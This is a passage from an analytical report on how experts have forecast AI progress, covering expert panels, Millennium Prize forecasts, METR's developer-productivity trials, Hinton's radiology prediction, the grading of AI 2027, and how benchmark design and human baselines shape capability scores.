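*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI researchers may include too many respondents who are optimistic about the field. If so, AI researchers as a whole expected even slower progress than the surveys suggest.

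### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute launched its monthly Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in June 2025 and recruited 339 prominent experts for it (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions, so their forecasts can be compared with the experts'.

In 2025, the median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. By September 2026, AI had reached 94% on a corrected version of the test.

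The panel's forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro, a hard programming test, proved wrong even sooner. In a survey that ran from November 20 to December 20, 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the test's hardest problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

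Some of that jump may have been luck. A reader commenting on the institute's article pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. That gives its score a standard error of √(0.33 × 0.67 / 15), or about 12 percentage points. Earlier models had each solved only one problem, but together they had solved three, so AI as a whole had advanced less than the best scores suggest. Still, Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 even higher, at 53%. The two figures may differ because the test's problems change over time.

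The panel did better on the length of software tasks that AI can complete with 80% reliability. For the end of 2026, the experts forecast 3.4 hours, the superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. AI had nearly reached the experts' figure by May, but their error was much smaller than on the programming test. The groups disagreed more about when AI would manage eight-hour tasks. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037.

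The public expected less progress than the experts on most questions. Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts, but when they disagreed, they tended to expect less progress. Murphy and colleagues found no systematic differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy specialists. This suggests that technical knowledge of AI didn't make forecasts much higher or lower.

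### The Millennium Prize forecasts

In August and September 2025, the panel estimated the chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem. The median expert said 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025). The superforecasters and the public gave similar answers.

The forecasts for 2027 and 2030 are hard to interpret because of the question's rules. A problem counts as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute says so, and the institute waits at least two years after a solution is published. To count by the end of 2027, a solution had to be published by the end of 2025, which rules out the Navier–Stokes result. Someone who forecast 0% for 2027 will therefore get a perfect Brier score, even if she believed that AI would never solve such a problem.

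Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also helps run the panel, noticed this rule. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he explains that he gave only 2% for 2027 because of it, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. Some experts also mentioned the rule. But a median of 10% for something the rules made almost impossible suggests that many experts ignored the rules and gave their opinion of AI's mathematical ability instead.

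The rule matters much less for the 2040 forecasts. The median expert put the chance of success by 2040, 15 years away, at 60%, but AI succeeded in about a year. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 30% or less, and another quarter put it at 81% or more.

The experts with low forecasts often argued from base rates. People had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years, and some of the problems were more than a century old. Others thought that the existing kind of AI model could never be creative enough and that progress would need an entirely new design. Those with high forecasts often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems and might do so within a year and a half. Mayland says this statement influenced his forecast more than anything else, though he had to consider whether it was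 hype. Hassabis's date turned out to be only slightly too early, although OpenAI was the first company to solve one of the problems.

Mayland also worried that he might be judging the problems by how hard they are for people. This is the human projection that Dreyfuss and Raux found among laypeople, and he tried to keep it out of his forecast. He still underestimated AI, but by less than most of the panel.

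*When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, was stricter. It asked when an AI working alone would solve one of the problems and have its solution published in a peer-reviewed journal. In January 2025, the median forecast was December 2033, with a 39% chance of success before 2030. By June 2026, three months before the Navier–Stokes result, the median had moved to December 2035 and the chance of success before 2030 had fallen to 27%. Only 17 people had made a forecast by then, too few to tell us much about forecasters in general, but the change shows that a forecast can get worse while AI is improving fast.

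### Revisions that go the same way

We can look for bias in a forecast before the event happens. If a forecaster uses her evidence well, she can't predict which way new evidence will push her, so her revisions should roughly cancel out over time. If they keep going in the same direction, she probably started too low or reacted too little to the evidence.

Forecasts have mostly shifted towards faster AI progress. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys of AI researchers, the predicted date moved 13 years earlier for machines outperforming people at every task and 48 years earlier for full automation of labour.

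The expert panel also revised its forecasts of how important AI will be in 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the average forecast rose from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters, from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts, and only from 7.18 to 7.25 among the public. This roughly halved the gap between superforecasters and experts and left the public further below both.

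Even people known for expecting very fast progress have had to predict earlier dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) describe how much AI was speeding up AI research by November 2026 as "very unexpected". Their fastest previous forecast gave an even chance that AI would replace human AI researchers before 2029. In November, all of them thought this would probably happen in 2027.

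These revisions, like the four tournament results, may share a cause, since AI progress sped up after 2024 and affected everyone's forecasts. A few revisions in the same direction are therefore only moderate evidence of bias.

### The dispute over "rapid progress"

One of the panel's most widely reported results can't be used to measure underrating, because the experts were predicting how the panel would judge AI progress, not estimating how likely each outcome was. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, and asked what share of the panel would choose each description as the best match in 2030. The experts' average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which Murphy and colleagues first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

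Critics objected that a share of votes isn't a probability. Suppose one expert is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" in 2030. Another thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so fast that everyone will choose "rapid", and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both could answer 23%, but only the second thinks that most of the panel might choose "rapid". The institute later changed its report to say that the average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose "rapid".

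The critics also thought the "slow" description was already ambitious. It included household robots that could make coffee and AI that could do about half of all freelance software jobs that take an expert eight hours, and anyone who expected less had no slower option. One of the report's authors replied that respondents only had to pick the best match, so "slow" also covered anything slower, and that the panel could understand this. This is fair, but the descriptions may still have influenced what people considered normal progress. The panel's forecasts of test scores and dates are better evidence because they avoid this problem.

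### A group that came close

The best counter-evidence comes from the AI Digest survey, in which 421 respondents made forecasts for 2025 that Epoch AI compared with the results. The median forecast was close on most of the tests. The last column below shows the median forecast improvement as a percentage of the actual improvement, so 100% would be perfect.

| Test | Score at the start | Median forecast | Result | Share of improvement expected |
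|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning research (RE-Bench) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| Fixing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 127% |
| Cybersecurity (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| Using a computer (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 98% |

On average, the forecasters expected 90% of the improvement that took place. They still leaned slightly towards underrating progress, since two of the five forecasts were clearly too low and one was clearly too high. The survey was open from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025. Dean and Lifland (2025) note in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that OpenAI announced o3 during that time, so some respondents knew about its much higher scores on two of the tests and others didn't.

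The AI Digest found most of the forecasters through social media and its own newsletter, so they were not a cross-section of experts. Although 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI, most of those had five years or less. Half of all respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. But this optimism doesn't seem to explain their accuracy, because those who expected such machines later predicted the test results at least as well. The forecasters may have done well because they followed AI closely and only had to look one year ahead.

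The AI Digest respondents expected faster progress on FrontierMath than most of the expert panel did. By January 2025, the respondents expected a score of 40% at the end of that year. In August, Todd told the panel that he expected 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of its members' forecasts. Most of the panel therefore expected a lower score a year later, even though its members were much more distinguished and had seven more months of evidence. Following AI closely seems to have been more useful than seniority, at least on this test.

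The AI Digest respondents did worse on questions other than test scores. They forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the dangers of its models in three areas, and gave probabilities of 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the models' ability to act on their own, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three. Using the two-square version of the Brier score, their average was

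2 × (0.4² + 0.35² + 0.7²) / 3 = 0.515

which is slightly worse than the 0.5 they would have got by saying 50% every time. Three ratings by one company are a small sample, though. The respondents also forecast barely half of AI companies' actual revenue, but overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

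### Specialists forecasting AI in their own field

The forecasters in these surveys mostly study AI or forecasting. To find out whether domain experts underrate AI, we need forecasts from people whose own work AI might do.

The clearest example of forecasters underestimating AI is the 2025 survey of biology experts and superforecasters, most of whom expected AI to match top virologists more than five years later than it did. Epoch AI says both groups drastically underestimated AI. If superforecasters made much the same mistake as the biologists, expertise in biology can't be its main cause.

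For mathematicians, the evidence comes from remarks rather than scores. In June 2025, the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute said that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the Millennium problems. AI solved one 15 months later. Also in the summer of 2025, a mathematician on the expert panel argued that olympiad problems were a poor guide, because gifted school students can solve them in an afternoon with known techniques, while a Millennium problem can take up a whole career. Another expert wrote that AI could apply known techniques to get new results, but only ones that top mathematicians would find very easy.

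These descriptions of AI may have been fair in the summer of 2025, but it was a mistake to expect its limits to last. By October 2026, when OpenAI published results on 372 open problems, the objection that AI produced only easy results was no longer convincing. In *The Mathocalypse*, the theoretical computer scientist Aaronson (2026) wrote that if mathematicians understood the clever new ideas in these papers, they could use them to do all sorts of new things.

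Many mathematicians were astonished. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected responses in the days after the announcement. Tim Santens wrote that he had thought one of the results was "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer was stunned to recognise a favourite technique of his own in the solutions to two seemingly unrelated problems. In November, Brune and van Erven (2026) wrote in *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* that AI was producing research-level proofs at a pace and cost that would have seemed implausible only a few years earlier. The debate had moved from whether AI could do research mathematics to what mathematicians should do about it. At a Royal Society meeting that autumn, Ben Green spoke of a possible golden age but warned that much of what mathematicians value was under threat, according to Plus Maths' *The end of human mathematics or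 AI golden age?*.

However, surprise at a result doesn't show what probability someone had given it. Someone who had given these results a 20% chance could reasonably be stunned by them, and people who weren't surprised had less reason to write in. People can also forget that they were wrong. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), Aaronson complains about people who say that nobody ever denied AI could do its latest feat, when they had denied it themselves. He recalls that twenty years ago, even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed that the time to panic was when AI solved Millennium problems. We can only know what mathematicians expected if someone asked them for probabilities beforehand, and the panel did not publish separate results for mathematicians.

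Superforecasters are the one group of specialists for whom we can make the comparison, and the result is the opposite. In early 2026, the expert panel forecast when AI would beat superforecasters' results on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting. Superforecasters expected this soonest, with a median forecast of 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public.

Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that many superforecasters didn't think beating the test would mean much. They objected that it compares new AI systems with human results from 2024, includes many questions about weather, sport and finance that favour machines, and gives AI many attempts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in this argument, but the objections are reasonable. An expert can expect AI to pass a test early and still have a low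 opinion of its abilities.

### Who lagged most

How many years late a forecast is depends heavily on how far ahead people were forecasting. AI researchers' forecast for the first solution to a Millennium Prize problem was 28 years too late, while the expert panel's forecast for software tasks was off by months. This doesn't show that AI researchers are worse forecasters, because a forecast about the end of 2026 can't be 28 years too late. Groups can be ranked only if they answered the same question at about the same time.

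On that basis, the public usually expected slower progress than the experts did, including a lower score on FrontierMath and much later dates for eight-hour software tasks. Superforecasters expected much slower progress than AI specialists in 2022, but by 2026 the gap had nearly closed, and on software tasks they expected slightly faster progress. This broadly matches Todd's ranking, in which the heads of AI companies made the most accurate forecasts. He suggests that when a company head said something would happen in six months, it usually took between six and 18 months.

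Todd's ranking is limited because he chose the questions, most of them depended on the same burst of progress, and he scored his own forecasts along with the others. He credits forecasters with getting some things right, such as expecting no large effects on GDP or employment by now. Their misses were mostly about AI's capabilities and revenue. For instance, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July.

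Domain experts don't have a clear place in this ranking. Virologists and mathematicians made some of the most memorable mistakes, but the superforecasters who answered the virology question also gave dates that were far too late, and the whole panel gave similar odds on the Millennium problems. The record is good evidence that most people underestimated AI progress after 2022 and that people who followed AI closely underestimated it less, but it doesn't show that knowing a field well makes someone underestimate what AI will do in it.

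## When experts overrated AI or were right to doubt it

Experts have also expected too much of AI, sometimes while using it every day. In other cases, they were right to doubt a system.

### Programmers who felt faster but were slower

Programmers can quickly check whether an AI's code works, but they can't see how long the same task would have taken them without AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at METR that measured this. The 16 participants were open-source developers who had spent an average of five years on their projects, which averaged over a million lines of code.

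Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI for that task. The developers completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours each. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, then among the best models.

| Source of the estimate | Effect of AI on the time a task takes |
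|---|---|
| 34 experts in economics | −39% |
| 54 experts in machine learning | −38% |
| Developers, before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers, after the study | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

A task that would have taken the developers 100 minutes without AI took 119 minutes with it, but they thought it had taken about 80. The confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so AI may have slowed them only slightly. Even a 2% slowdown would mean they had overestimated AI, which they thought had saved them about 20% of their time.

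The developers were too optimistic by 43 percentage points, and the outside experts by 57 or 58, even though the outsiders had detailed information about the study and could earn money for accuracy. The developers, who knew the code, misjudged the difference AI made but were good at judging the tasks themselves. Their forecasts of how long each task would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times.

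Screen recordings and interviews suggest some reasons for the slowdown. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. Checking and cleaning up its work took 9% of their time. The AI also lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects. Some developers said working with AI took less effort, which may be why it felt faster.

Becker and colleagues warn against generalising from this result to small new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI might have saved a lot of time. They also had early evidence that AI working alone could often write the core of a fix for these projects but left out tests and documentation. An assessment that checked only whether the core worked would have given the AI a good score, even though the developer would still have had to add the missing parts.

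### What has changed since the trial

METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who returned from the first trial, AI cut completion times by an estimated 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the 47 new developers, the estimated reduction was 4%, and the confidence interval also included zero.

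METR thinks the true savings were probably larger. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30 to 50% of those who did take part held back some tasks for the same reason. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI, and AI saves 10% of the time on six of them and 70% on the other four. In total, AI saves 6 × 1 + 4 × 7 = 34 of the 100 hours. If she keeps the four tasks with 70% savings out of the experiment, the researchers will measure a saving of only 10%.

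If the estimate for the returning developers is about right, the 24% time saving that developers expected in early 2025 had become nearly accurate by the end of the year. When AI is improving quickly, an overestimate of its abilities may soon become accurate.

Programmers' own reports are still a poor guide to the size of the benefit. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. On three questions about the value of their work, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times the value without AI. METR's own staff, many of whom presumably knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. The researchers could look at public work by two of them and were confident that both had exaggerated.

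There is better evidence that newer models help more than older ones. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants tried to make a program run faster using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 got as far in about 4.4 hours as the others did in eight, making them about 1.8 times as fast. Since everyone had AI, this doesn't show how much time AI saves compared with working without it.

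### Research ideas that looked better on paper

Experts can also overrate AI's work when they judge it by reading it. In an earlier experiment, researchers in natural language processing (how computers handle language) rated an AI's research ideas above those of human experts. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested what happened when people carried out the ideas.

They randomly assigned ideas to 43 researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours each running the experiments and writing a short paper. Of these ideas, 24 came from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 19 from people. Another 58 experts then reviewed the finished projects without knowing where the ideas had come from. The table gives the average scores out of 10.

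| Measure | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI's scores fell significantly more than the human scores on all four measures. They also ended up lower, but that difference isn't significant if each idea counts once. It is significant on three of the four measures if each of the 181 reviews counts separately, but reviews of the same project aren't independent. The study therefore shows that experts had been too generous to the AI's ideas compared with the human ones, but not that the AI's ideas were worse.

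The first reviewers often assumed that a proposed method would work. Reviewers who saw the results could also notice missing comparisons, high costs and weak experiments. The AI's plans were sometimes unrealistic. One impressed reviewers because it included ratings from native speakers of several languages, but the researcher who carried it out used an AI to do the rating instead. Six of the AI's ideas had a human evaluation replaced in this way, though excluding them doesn't change the result.

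Human projection might explain part of the reviewers' mistake. A person who can write a detailed, fluent research plan has usually thought about whether it will work, but an AI that writes one may not have. Si and colleagues didn't test this explanation. If it is right, projection makes people judge a chatbot too harshly when it makes a silly mistake and too generously when its mistakes are hard to see.

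All of the ideas concerned ways of prompting language models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now more than two years old, so the scores are weak evidence about the ideas of current models. Reviewers may well still find it hard to judge ideas before they are carried out. Even for the human ideas, scores from before and after the work was done were mostly only weakly correlated.

### Hinton and the radiologists

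In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. According to The New Republic, he thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten. Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that the two other AI researchers on stage didn't object. Gans distinguishes Hinton's prediction about AI from his advice to stop training radiologists.

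The advice was bad. The United States has about 10% more active radiologists than it had ten years ago and still has a shortage, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*. Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025. The US government expects radiology jobs to grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations, according to CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*. The writer in The New Republic, a trainee doctor, knew at least a few people who had chosen other careers because of such predictions.

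Hinton was much more accurate about reading images, which he said in 2025 was all he had meant. Knowable Magazine reports that AI now interprets some images as well as trained radiologists, and sometimes better. Even CheXpert, the 2019 program that Agarwal and colleagues tested, was at least roughly as accurate as a typical radiologist. A radiologist who dismissed the whole prediction in 2016 would have been right about her job but would have underestimated how well AI could read images, one of her main tasks.

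Radiologists also advise other doctors, monitor patients and carry out procedures. The public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Demand matters too, since caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. Suppose reading scans takes 60% of a radiologist's time and AI halves it. Each case then takes 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 times as long as before. With 25% more cases, hospitals need

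1.25 × 0.7 = 0.875

times as many radiologists, a drop of only 12.5%. If the number of cases rose by 43%, they would need as many as before.

AI can replace many more radiologists where reading scans is most of the job and demand is steady. *AI Didn't Replace the Radiologist. It Replaced the Junior One* (Gong, Li and Liu, 2026) describes iKang, a Chinese company that provides health checks at more than 150 branches. An AI now marks suspicious areas on each scan before a radiologist reads it. The company cut its radiologists from 400 to 160 while still reading about 8 million images a year, and says accuracy improved.

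iKang estimated that AI halved the reading time. That alone would have left work for about 200 radiologists. iKang also moved most of the reading to 16 regional centres and paid the remaining radiologists to read more, which could account for the further drop of 40. To predict the effect on jobs, Hinton would have needed to know how radiologists spend their time, who pays them and how fast demand was growing, as well as how good AI would become.

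### A scenario that was too fast, then perhaps too slow

Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published *AI 2027* in April 2025. In this scenario, AI takes over coding and then AI research during 2027, leading to AI far more capable than any person. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that progress on measurable quantities had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario.

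One of the largest misses was on the software test SWE-bench Verified, where the scenario had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached only 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13. Lifland and Kokotajlo concluded that they had also overestimated how much AI was already speeding up AI research in early 2025, much as the developers in METR's study had overestimated its effect on their own work. OpenAI's annualised revenue, however, reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion.

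The grade depends on how one averages the predictions. Averaging by category gives a pace of 58 to 66%, while the median of the individual predictions is 84%. In July 2026, with more data, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised their overall estimate to about 75%.

Lifland and colleagues changed their minds much more in November. METR had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with roughly 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Lifland's group calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

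The size of the acceleration is very uncertain. METR's estimates run from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how one analyses the test scores, and the estimate is 1.4 when other companies' models are included (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). If 1.4 is right and AI still causes 80% of the increase, AI alone would raise the pace to 1 + 0.8 × 0.4 ≈ 1.3 times the old one, instead of 1.7. Outsiders can't check much of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

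*AI 2027* overestimated how fast AI would progress in 2025, but its forecast for 2027 may turn out to be about right or even too cautious. Someone who graded it only in February would have counted it as a clear case of experts overrating AI.

### Doctors who were right to be sceptical

Specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center helped train IBM's Watson for Oncology to recommend cancer treatments. *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations* (Somashekhar et al., 2018) compared its advice with doctors' decisions for 638 patients in Bangalore. Watson's advice matched 73% of the doctors' original decisions, and 93% after the doctors reviewed the disputed cases again. *Concordance Study Between IBM Watson for Oncology and Clinical Practice for Patients with Cancer in China* (Zhou et al., 2019) found agreement in 96% of ovarian cancer cases but only 12% of stomach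 cancer cases.

These figures measure agreement with doctors, not whether patients did better. When the program and a doctor disagreed, either could have been right. But some of the disagreement over stomach cancer arose because doctors in China and the United States use different drugs. A Chinese doctor could therefore reasonably object that the advice didn't suit her patients, even if the program was accurate in New York.

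More serious doubts came out in 2018, when Ross and Swetlitz of the medical news site STAT described internal IBM documents in *IBM’s Watson supercomputer recommended ‘unsafe and incorrect’ cancer treatments*. IBM's specialists and customers had found several examples of dangerous advice. According to the documents, IBM had trained the program on a small number of invented patients instead of real ones. A doctor in Florida told the company that his hospital couldn't use it for most cases. The documents justified distrust, but a list of bad examples doesn't show how often the program was wrong, so we can't tell from it whether critics judged the program's accuracy correctly.

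Better data exist for a program that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, whose software stores patient records for many American hospitals, developed the program, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) checked its scores against 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

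| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

Epic's sepsis prediction program caught 33% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. It scored a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without it 63% of the time, whereas Epic had reported 76 to 83%. Changing the alert threshold would trade missed cases for false alarms, but it wouldn't improve the 63%.

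The program was even less useful than these numbers suggest, because doctors had usually noticed the sepsis themselves. Only 183 alerts, about one in 38, were for patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. A doctor who thought the alerts rarely told her anything useful would have been right. But Wong and colleagues didn't ask doctors for their opinions, so we don't know how many were sceptical. The study also covered only one hospital system, and the program may have done better elsewhere.

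### Tests, workplaces and missing feedback

The virologists and mathematicians who underrated AI were wrong about problems with checkable answers. Most of the overestimates were about something broader, such as hours saved, a finished research project or a whole profession. An AI can be good at the parts of a job and still fail at the job. If a task has ten steps and the AI gets each one right 95% of the time, it will finish the task without a mistake only about 60% of the time (0.95^10). People may therefore overrate an AI as a worker if they know only how it does on single steps, or underrate it on the steps if they have seen only its finished work.

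This gap still exists for the newest models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI set for an employee, not even the two that scored highest on its capabilities index. Other parts of a business can also limit what AI achieves. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 companies and found that AI agents made programmers more productive at coding, but output rose by less because checking the code took longer. A programmer who correctly judges how much faster she writes code could therefore still overestimate how much more software her company will release.

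Domain experts can better judge how AI will affect their work because they know the workplace. The developers' forecasts were too high, but less so than the outsiders'. Radiologists knew that their job involved more than reading scans. Knowing the workplace helps less in predicting what the next model will be able to do, which may be why experts can correctly doubt a product but still underestimate the technology.

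Missing feedback can lead people to underrate or overrate a tool. Clinicians who seldom learned how their predictions turned out kept overrating themselves relative to a formula. METR's developers never saw how long a task would have taken without AI, so they kept overrating the AI. Both groups held on to their initial beliefs. Nina Kottler, a radiology AI executive quoted by Knowable Magazine, says that a silly false alarm can make radiologists dismiss an AI, but that they may also come to trust its answers too much over time.

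### Which mistakes people remember

These cases aren't a random sample, so they can't show how often experts overrate AI. METR's trial became famous partly because its result was surprising. People remember Hinton's remark because it was confident, and few quote the more cautious things other AI researchers said in 2016. Hospitals that test a program have less reason to publish the result when it works as advertised than when it fails.

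The same problem affects the evidence for underrating. When AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, old remarks that it was nowhere near doing so became worth quoting. Suppose experts badly underrate 50 systems and badly overrate another 50. If people remember half of the surprising successes but only a tenth of the disappointments, they will remember 25 cases of underrating and 5 of overrating, and conclude that when experts badly misjudge AI, they underrate it five times out of six. In a field where failures make the news and successes don't, people would conclude that experts mostly overrate it.

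Timing also makes underrating easier to notice while forecasts are still open. Suppose experts expect AI to reach each of ten milestones in 2030, but it reaches five in 2026 and the other five in 2034. At the end of 2026, every visible mistake is an underestimate, even though the experts were too optimistic about half of the milestones. Forecasts that AI would need until 2030 or later to match top virologists or solve a Millennium problem have this weakness, because an early success can prove them wrong years before a late one could. Forecasts for a fixed date, such as the test scores that AI Digest respondents predicted for the end of 2025, are fairer evidence because overestimates and underestimates become visible at the same time.

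## How expert judgment enters capability tests, and how to correct it

Test scores for a fixed date are fairer evidence than remembered surprises, but experts also shape the tests. They write the questions, supply the human scores for comparison, grade work that has no answer key, and decide what result would count as dangerous. A mistake in any of these steps can make an AI look weaker or stronger than it is, even to someone who reads the final score correctly.

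### Questions that AI had already failed

Nearly 1,000 specialists wrote the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, which cover over a hundred subjects, from abstract algebra to hummingbird tendons. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and colleagues (2026) describe the selection process in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. The organisers first tested each question on several leading models and rejected any that the models could answer. The specialists made more than 70,000 attempts. About 13,000 of these produced questions that the models could not answer, which then went to human reviewers. The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes for the best questions.

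The first scores were therefore low partly by design, as the organisers acknowledge. GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1 scored 8%. GPT-5, released after the test, scored 25.3%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2%, though it could use tools.

In early 2025, the best models got about 8% on an expert-level exam, but more than four in five attempts to write a suitable question for it had failed to stump the models. That failure rate gives a very different impression from the 8% score, which could easily have led a reader to conclude that AI knew almost nothing at that level. The failure rate isn't a score for any one model, though, because several models tried each question and specialists could revise a question and try again.

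Filtering also exaggerates later progress. Suppose an old model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and a new one answers 70 correctly, including 16 of the 40 the old model got wrong. If the test keeps only those 40 questions, the old model scores 0% and the new one 40%, so a 10-point improvement looks like a 40-point one. An expert who trusted the old model's score would underrate AI, and one who extrapolated from both scores would expect too much of the next model.

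The filter can make a well-calibrated model look overconfident. If a model is 80% sure of each of 100 answers and gets 80 right, it is well calibrated. But on a test that keeps only the 20 questions it got wrong, the same model will appear 80% sure and never correct. The organisers found that models often gave wrong answers to the exam with high confidence, and the filter probably explains part of this. GPT-5's overconfidence is better evidence of real overconfidence, since GPT-5 wasn't used to filter the questions. Test designers could avoid much of the confusion by also publishing scores on a random sample of the unfiltered questions.

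### Which people set the human baseline

A human baseline is the score a specified group of people gets on the same test as the AI. "Humanity's Last Exam" describes a marked gap between AI and the "expert human frontier", but reports scores only for models. The gap is inferred from the fact that some specialist knew the answer to each question.

Physics makes up 9% of the exam. A physics professor who could answer 60% of the physics questions and 5% of the others would score

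0.09 × 60% + 0.91 × 5% = 10%

while a team with an equally good specialist in every subject would score 60%. On these invented figures, an AI with 8% was far behind the team but nearly level with the professor. Both comparisons are fair, but a report that says only "human experts" leaves readers to guess which one it means.

The number of specialists tested matters too. If specialists' scores on a set of X-rays have a standard deviation of 15 points, the average of three specialists has a standard error of 15/√3 = 8.7 points. That is more than the 8-point lead of our X-ray system, which scores 80 when the average specialist scores 72. With 15 specialists, the standard error is 3.9 points, about half the lead. But testing more specialists doesn't correct for bias in who volunteers. Those who are proud of their skill may be the most willing to take a test, which would make the profession look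 too good however many were tested.

A baseline also needs realistic working conditions. People should have the time, tools and incentives they would have at work, and the AI should have the software that a serious user would give it. Microsoft's 2025 test of physicians on difficult cases lacked these conditions, because the physicians could not use textbooks or consult colleagues.

Some measures of AI depend on a human baseline even though they don't report a human score. METR's time horizon rates an AI by the length of the tasks it can complete, based on how long they take skilled people. In a note for METR (2026), one of the measure's main authors complains that many people overstate its precision, and says that time horizons had grown about sixfold in nine months. That is a doubling every three and a half months. If the people who set the times were twice as slow as an experienced employee,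 the tasks would appear twice as long and the AI's time horizon would double. This could badly mislead a manager deciding what work to give an AI today. But at that pace the error equals only three and a half months of progress, so it would barely affect a forecast for 2030.

### Grading work that has no answer key

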